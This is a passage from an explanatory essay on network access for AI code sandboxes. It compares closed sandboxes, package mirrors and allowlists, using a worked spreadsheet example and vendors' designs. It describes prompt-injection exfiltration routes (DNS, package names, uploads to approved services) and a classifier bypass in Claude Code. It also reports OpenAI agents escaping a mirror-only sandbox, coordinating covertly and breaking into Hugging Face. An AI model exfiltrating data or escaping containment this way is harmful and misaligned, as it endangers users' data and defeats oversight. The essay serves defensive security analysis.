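An S3 endpoint policy fails both tests, but it would stop an upload to a stranger's bucket. Similarly, a package mirror would stop code from publishing a package. Such controls are worth having if the sandbox can reach the service they protect.

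Claude's "no network egress" setting may not match the last row. Anthropic writes that switching off network access "eliminates this risk entirely", but adds that connectors can still communicate. Paul's attack didn't need the code sandbox, so the setting wouldn't have stopped it. It is also unknown whether Zenity Labs' DNS leak worked with network access switched off.

A sandbox that keeps some network access can stop both thefts by combining credential binding with a proxy that handles all lookups. Code could still send data to an attacker's account on any other approved service that lacks a similar check. If the sandbox needs GitHub, for example, the vendor would also have to limit requests to the user's own repositories, as Claude Tag's relay does.

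## What does a closed sandbox cost, and what should the default be?

Users of a sandbox with no network access mainly go without packages the vendor hasn't preinstalled and data newer than their own files. Vendors can supply much of both without connecting the sandbox to the network while it holds private data. A closed sandbox is therefore the better default for people who can't judge the risk, although developers who work with public data may have good reasons to open it.

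### One spreadsheet under four settings

Suppose a finance manager uploads a confidential spreadsheet of unpaid invoices in several currencies. The manager wants the amounts converted at today's exchange rates and an estimate of when each customer will pay. The estimate needs a library for survival analysis, a statistical method for predicting how long something will take, and the container doesn't have it. One customer's comment in the spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to send the file to an attacker.

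The table assumes that each filter works as configured and that, in the first three settings, code can't look up outside domain names.

| Setting | Uncommon library | Today's rates | How the spreadsheet could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Not available | Not available | Not from the code; connectors and web tools may remain open |
| Read-only package mirror | Installs | Not available | In short pieces, through the names of requested packages |
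| Domain allowlist | Installs | Available if the source is on the list | Through an upload to an attacker's account at an approved service |
| Open internet | Installs | Available | Through an upload to any server |

The manager can still get most of the work done without a network. Downloading a table of exchange rates and uploading it takes a minute or two, though doing this every morning becomes tedious. The model can probably write a basic survival estimate itself with the libraries it has, but the manager then relies on new code instead of a widely tested library and may not notice a mistake.

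A mirror supplies the library but not the exchange rates. A typical allowlist may not provide the rates either. Claude's standard list includes no exchange-rate service, so the code would get the same library as from a mirror but could also contact GitHub and Anthropic's API.

The manager would be better off with a shorter list containing only a read-only mirror and the website of the central bank that publishes the rates. The bank controls everything behind its hostname, so an attacker can't open an account there to receive the file. Code could still put stolen text in a web address, but the text would end up in the bank's logs. None of Claude's four network settings offers this combination, because an organization's owner can add hosts to the standard list but can't start from an empty one.

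Open access is the most convenient setting, especially if the model turns out to need another source partway through a task. It also makes data theft easiest, because the attacker can use any server.

### What people did when ChatGPT's sandbox was closed

ChatGPT's code interpreter couldn't download packages when it first appeared, so some users uploaded them manually. Willison describes doing this in April 2023 in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*. He downloaded Python packages to his computer as wheels, which are ready-to-install package files, and uploaded them to the chat. ChatGPT installed them for the rest of the session. To use his own library, sqlite-utils, he also had to upload its dependencies, except for three that the container already had.

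Willison then added whole programming languages. Deno, which runs JavaScript, comes as a single program, so he could upload it directly. For Lua, he had to find out which version of Linux the container used, run the same version on his Mac, install Lua there and copy out the program.

By July 2024, Nico Ritschel had automated the job with a custom GPT, as Willison reports in *pip install GPT*. GPTs could call outside servers through Actions, and an Action could return up to ten files to the code interpreter's disk. Ritschel's server fetched a package from the public registry and, if necessary, split it into pieces of at most 9.5 MB. ChatGPT then reassembled any pieces and installed the package.

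These were enthusiasts, and their efforts don't show how many ordinary users missed packages. OpenAI's decisions are better evidence of demand. It had added a package mirror by January 2026, and it now lets paying subscribers run code with internet access in ChatGPT Work.

The workarounds also created security risks. A wheel uploaded by hand can contain malicious code, although in a closed sandbox that code has no connection for sending data out. Ritschel's method let a stranger control, through a server, which code ran alongside the user's files. People who want packages badly enough may use such workarounds anyway, which is a reason for vendors to provide a read-only mirror themselves.

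### Fetching first and working offline

Preinstalling packages is the simplest way to make a closed sandbox useful. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a container image called "universal", which has common languages, packages and tools, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. But a vendor can't preinstall everything, and projects often need particular versions.

Codex therefore also separated the time when a task could use the network from the time when the agent was working. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this two-phase design as of May 2026:

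1. **Preparation.** OpenAI creates a container with the developer's code in it.
2. **Setup.** A script installs the packages the project needs, with full internet access. It can also use secrets, such as the password for a private package store.
3. **Disconnection.** OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off network access.
4. **Work.** The agent reads and edits the code and runs tests offline.

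Closing the connection before the agent starts reading protects against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with a script that sends a description of the developer's latest change to an outside server. If an offline agent runs the script, the upload fails.

The drawback of a closed sandbox is that someone has to know in advance what the agent will need. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wanted Codex to run a project's tests and fix the failures, but Codex couldn't install the packages. Another user solved this by putting the installation command in the setup script. A third followed that advice and still got errors from one package.

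The design also leaves a gap during setup, when the network is open and the developer's code is already in the container. Installing a package can run code from that package, so a malicious package could read the project, and possibly the secrets, while it has network access. Homebrew, a package manager for Macs and Linux, is addressing this by splitting installation into two phases. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Sandboxing*, it downloads packages with network access and then installs them without it, so code that runs during installation has no connection.

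The same principle could apply to the finance manager's task. The assistant would download the library and the rates, disconnect, and only then copy the spreadsheet into the container. In a chat, though, the model often has to read the spreadsheet to determine what to download. It could then use a separate container, without the spreadsheet, to fetch the missing items, but the names it chose to request could carry out a little data, as they can with a package mirror.

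On 30 September 2026, OpenAI launched a new version of Codex Cloud. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), the announcement on the company's forum, emphasizes reusable environments with the code, packages and settings already in place. Preparation still comes first, but it is less clear that the work phase is offline by default. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) advises users to begin with a "Package managers" preset or a list of their own domains, but doesn't give the default. A program can also now use a secret during the task, but only through a placeholder, as in Claude Tag.

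Other coding agents stay connected while they work. Anthropic also lets developers run a setup script before Claude Code starts a cloud session, but the session can still reach sites on the default allowlist afterwards. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a firewall with a list of approved package sources. If the firewall blocks a request while Copilot is proposing a code change, a warning appears in the change's description. Such warnings could make a closed default less frustrating, because users would know why something failed.

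### Why a tighter boundary can mean fewer interruptions

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that its sandbox for Claude Code had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The sandbox uses operating system features to limit each command. Commands can read files and change those in the project folder, but by default they can't use the network.

Claude Code had to ask permission for most commands without these limits, because almost any command might damage the computer or send data out. Now it can run a test program fifty times without asking, because a bad command can do little harm beyond the project. It asks only when a command needs something outside the boundary, such as a new host. Users may also judge these prompts more carefully, because fewer prompts tire them less.

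The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, who may work differently from other developers. It also measures convenience, not how many leaks the sandbox prevented. A filter that blocked nothing would have reduced the number of prompts at least as much, and the first public version behaved that way for users who set an empty allowlist.

Claude Code's auto mode also reduces interruptions, by having a classifier check each action. According to Willison (2026), Rehberger published an attack on it in August 2026 that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded an archive, then ran apparently harmless code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted outbound network access. That restriction would still apply to the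 malicious program after the classifier had let it start.

The benefit is smaller for chat assistants. Claude's chat product doesn't ask the user to approve each command, so a closed sandbox can't save many prompts. Users mostly notice the closed network when an installation fails.

### Vendors: offer modes and document the risk

When OpenAI first let Codex use the internet in June 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that access was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs". He advised that "people should read about the risks carefully and use when it makes sense" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). OpenAI still describes user control as part of its approach. In *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer at the company presents user-managed file and network limits as an addition to the model's training.

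Offering a choice makes sense because the vendor doesn't know what is in the sandbox. Open access is much riskier for the finance manager than for a researcher analysing public weather records. A single strict setting would burden the researcher to protect the manager, and might push both towards workarounds.

But a choice protects people only if they understand the options, and an option that looks moderate can be quite permissive. As of May 2026, OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex listed about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. PromptArmor wrote that researchers had already demonstrated ways to exfiltrate data through the preset. OpenAI also lets users restrict requests to methods meant for reading, such as GET. That blocks ordinary uploads, but if the google.com entry includes its subdomains, code could still submit data to an attacker's Google Form.

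Convenience also gives a developer in a hurry a reason to pick AgentCore's riskiest mode, public mode. In a statement to BeyondTrust, AWS described it as the easiest to use, with no required configuration, and recommended it for development and testing. VPC mode is the most secure but takes the most work.

### Researchers: the labels promise too much

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) puts "Sandbox" in quotation marks because AWS had advertised complete isolation, but BeyondTrust got data out through DNS. AWS withdrew its first fix and decided to change its documentation instead, which didn't help customers who didn't reread it. Rehberger made a similar complaint about Claude's "package managers only" setting, which also allowed connections to Anthropic's own API.

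A wrong label does harm because people rely on it when they decide on other protections, such as how much data the code may read. Anthropic also claimed too much when it announced the Claude Code sandbox. It promised that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but had to fix the empty-list flaw within weeks.

Vendors can fairly answer that no short label can describe every exception. In computer security, "sandbox" often means isolating the computation, which AWS did well. BeyondTrust itself praised the virtual machines AWS used. In a post on containment, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from a different kind of control that determines what the agent may do there.

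This answer works for "sandbox" but not for "only" or "complete isolation", which are specific claims that a customer can test. Vendors could avoid the problem by showing the full list of hosts next to the setting and marking those where strangers can have accounts. Willison complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's May 2026 write-up of its own failures as an exception.

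### Green: sandboxes may not hold capable agents

Both of those positions assume that a well-configured sandbox would work. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gives reasons to doubt this in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, citing the OpenAI agents that escaped through a package mirror and broke into Hugging Face. The mirror was the agents' only permitted exit, one of the most restrictive arrangements short of no network at all. By late May 2026 the agents had found a series of previously unknown flaws in it, and they also used it as a message board to divide up work.

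Green's larger point is that agents can pass harmful instructions to each other. The agents had separate sandboxes but shared a package cache, and instructions that one left there changed what others did. Green calls this "the two halves of a worm", a malicious program that spreads by itself. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the text to the next one. Office assistants share email, Slack and documents in much the same way. If the finance manager's assistant copied the hidden instruction into a report, a colleague's assistant might follow it, even if neither sandbox had network access. Green notes that nobody has yet seen such a worm outside a laboratory.

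Schneier (2026), a security writer, takes a similar view of virtual machines in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. He quotes a tester who had GPT-5.6-Cyber try to break out of a standard virtual machine and concluded that the machine was "not enough" to contain a model skilled at hacking.

Willison quotes a partial reply from the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with suitable tools, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Green's own account gives this some support. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing, and the company later rebuilt the server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Better maintenance and monitoring might have stopped the agents much earlier.

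The OpenAI agents were also taking a hacking test and had weeks to look for a way out, unlike an assistant that works on a spreadsheet for ten minutes. Green's argument is therefore a weaker objection to sandboxes for everyday chat than to sandboxes for long-running agents, and it isn't a reason to open the network in either case. Every exit, including a mirror, is software that an agent can attack, so a sandbox with fewer exits gives the agent less software to attack.

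### Who makes the choice

Consumers usually have one on/off setting for network access and no security team. Anthropic turns access on by default for personal plans and off for Enterprise organizations. This fits poorly with its own principle, as InfoQ summarizes it, that containment should reflect how much meaningful oversight a user can provide. There is a case for the current defaults, since companies tend to hold more valuable data and a consumer whose package installation failed might never find the setting. A read-only package mirror would prevent most of those failures without connecting the sandbox to services where an attacker can have an account. The best default for consumers is therefore preinstalled packages and a closely monitored mirror, with no other outbound connections from the code. The assistant could ask before connecting to a particular site and warn the user if strangers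 can receive data there.

A company administrator can set a stricter or looser rule for everyone and has more time to study it. OpenAI lets administrators decide whether users may turn on internet access for Codex. But the defaults of other products can also affect what the agent can reach. The new Codex Cloud can connect to a company's computers through Tailscale, which links them in a private network. Tailscale warns that Codex could by default reach nearly everything on that network, and advises customers to set limits, especially if they still use the default rule that lets all devices contact each other. An administrator who approves the connection has to limit it in both Tailscale and Codex.

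Developers are the group best able to understand AgentCore's modes, but a bad choice puts their customers' data at risk, and those customers may never learn that the setting exists. A developer can reasonably use public mode to test an agent on invented data, but may leave it on when real customers arrive. This is more likely because AWS's sample code selects public mode. AWS could reduce the risk by selecting sandbox mode in its samples, so that developers would have to open the network deliberately.
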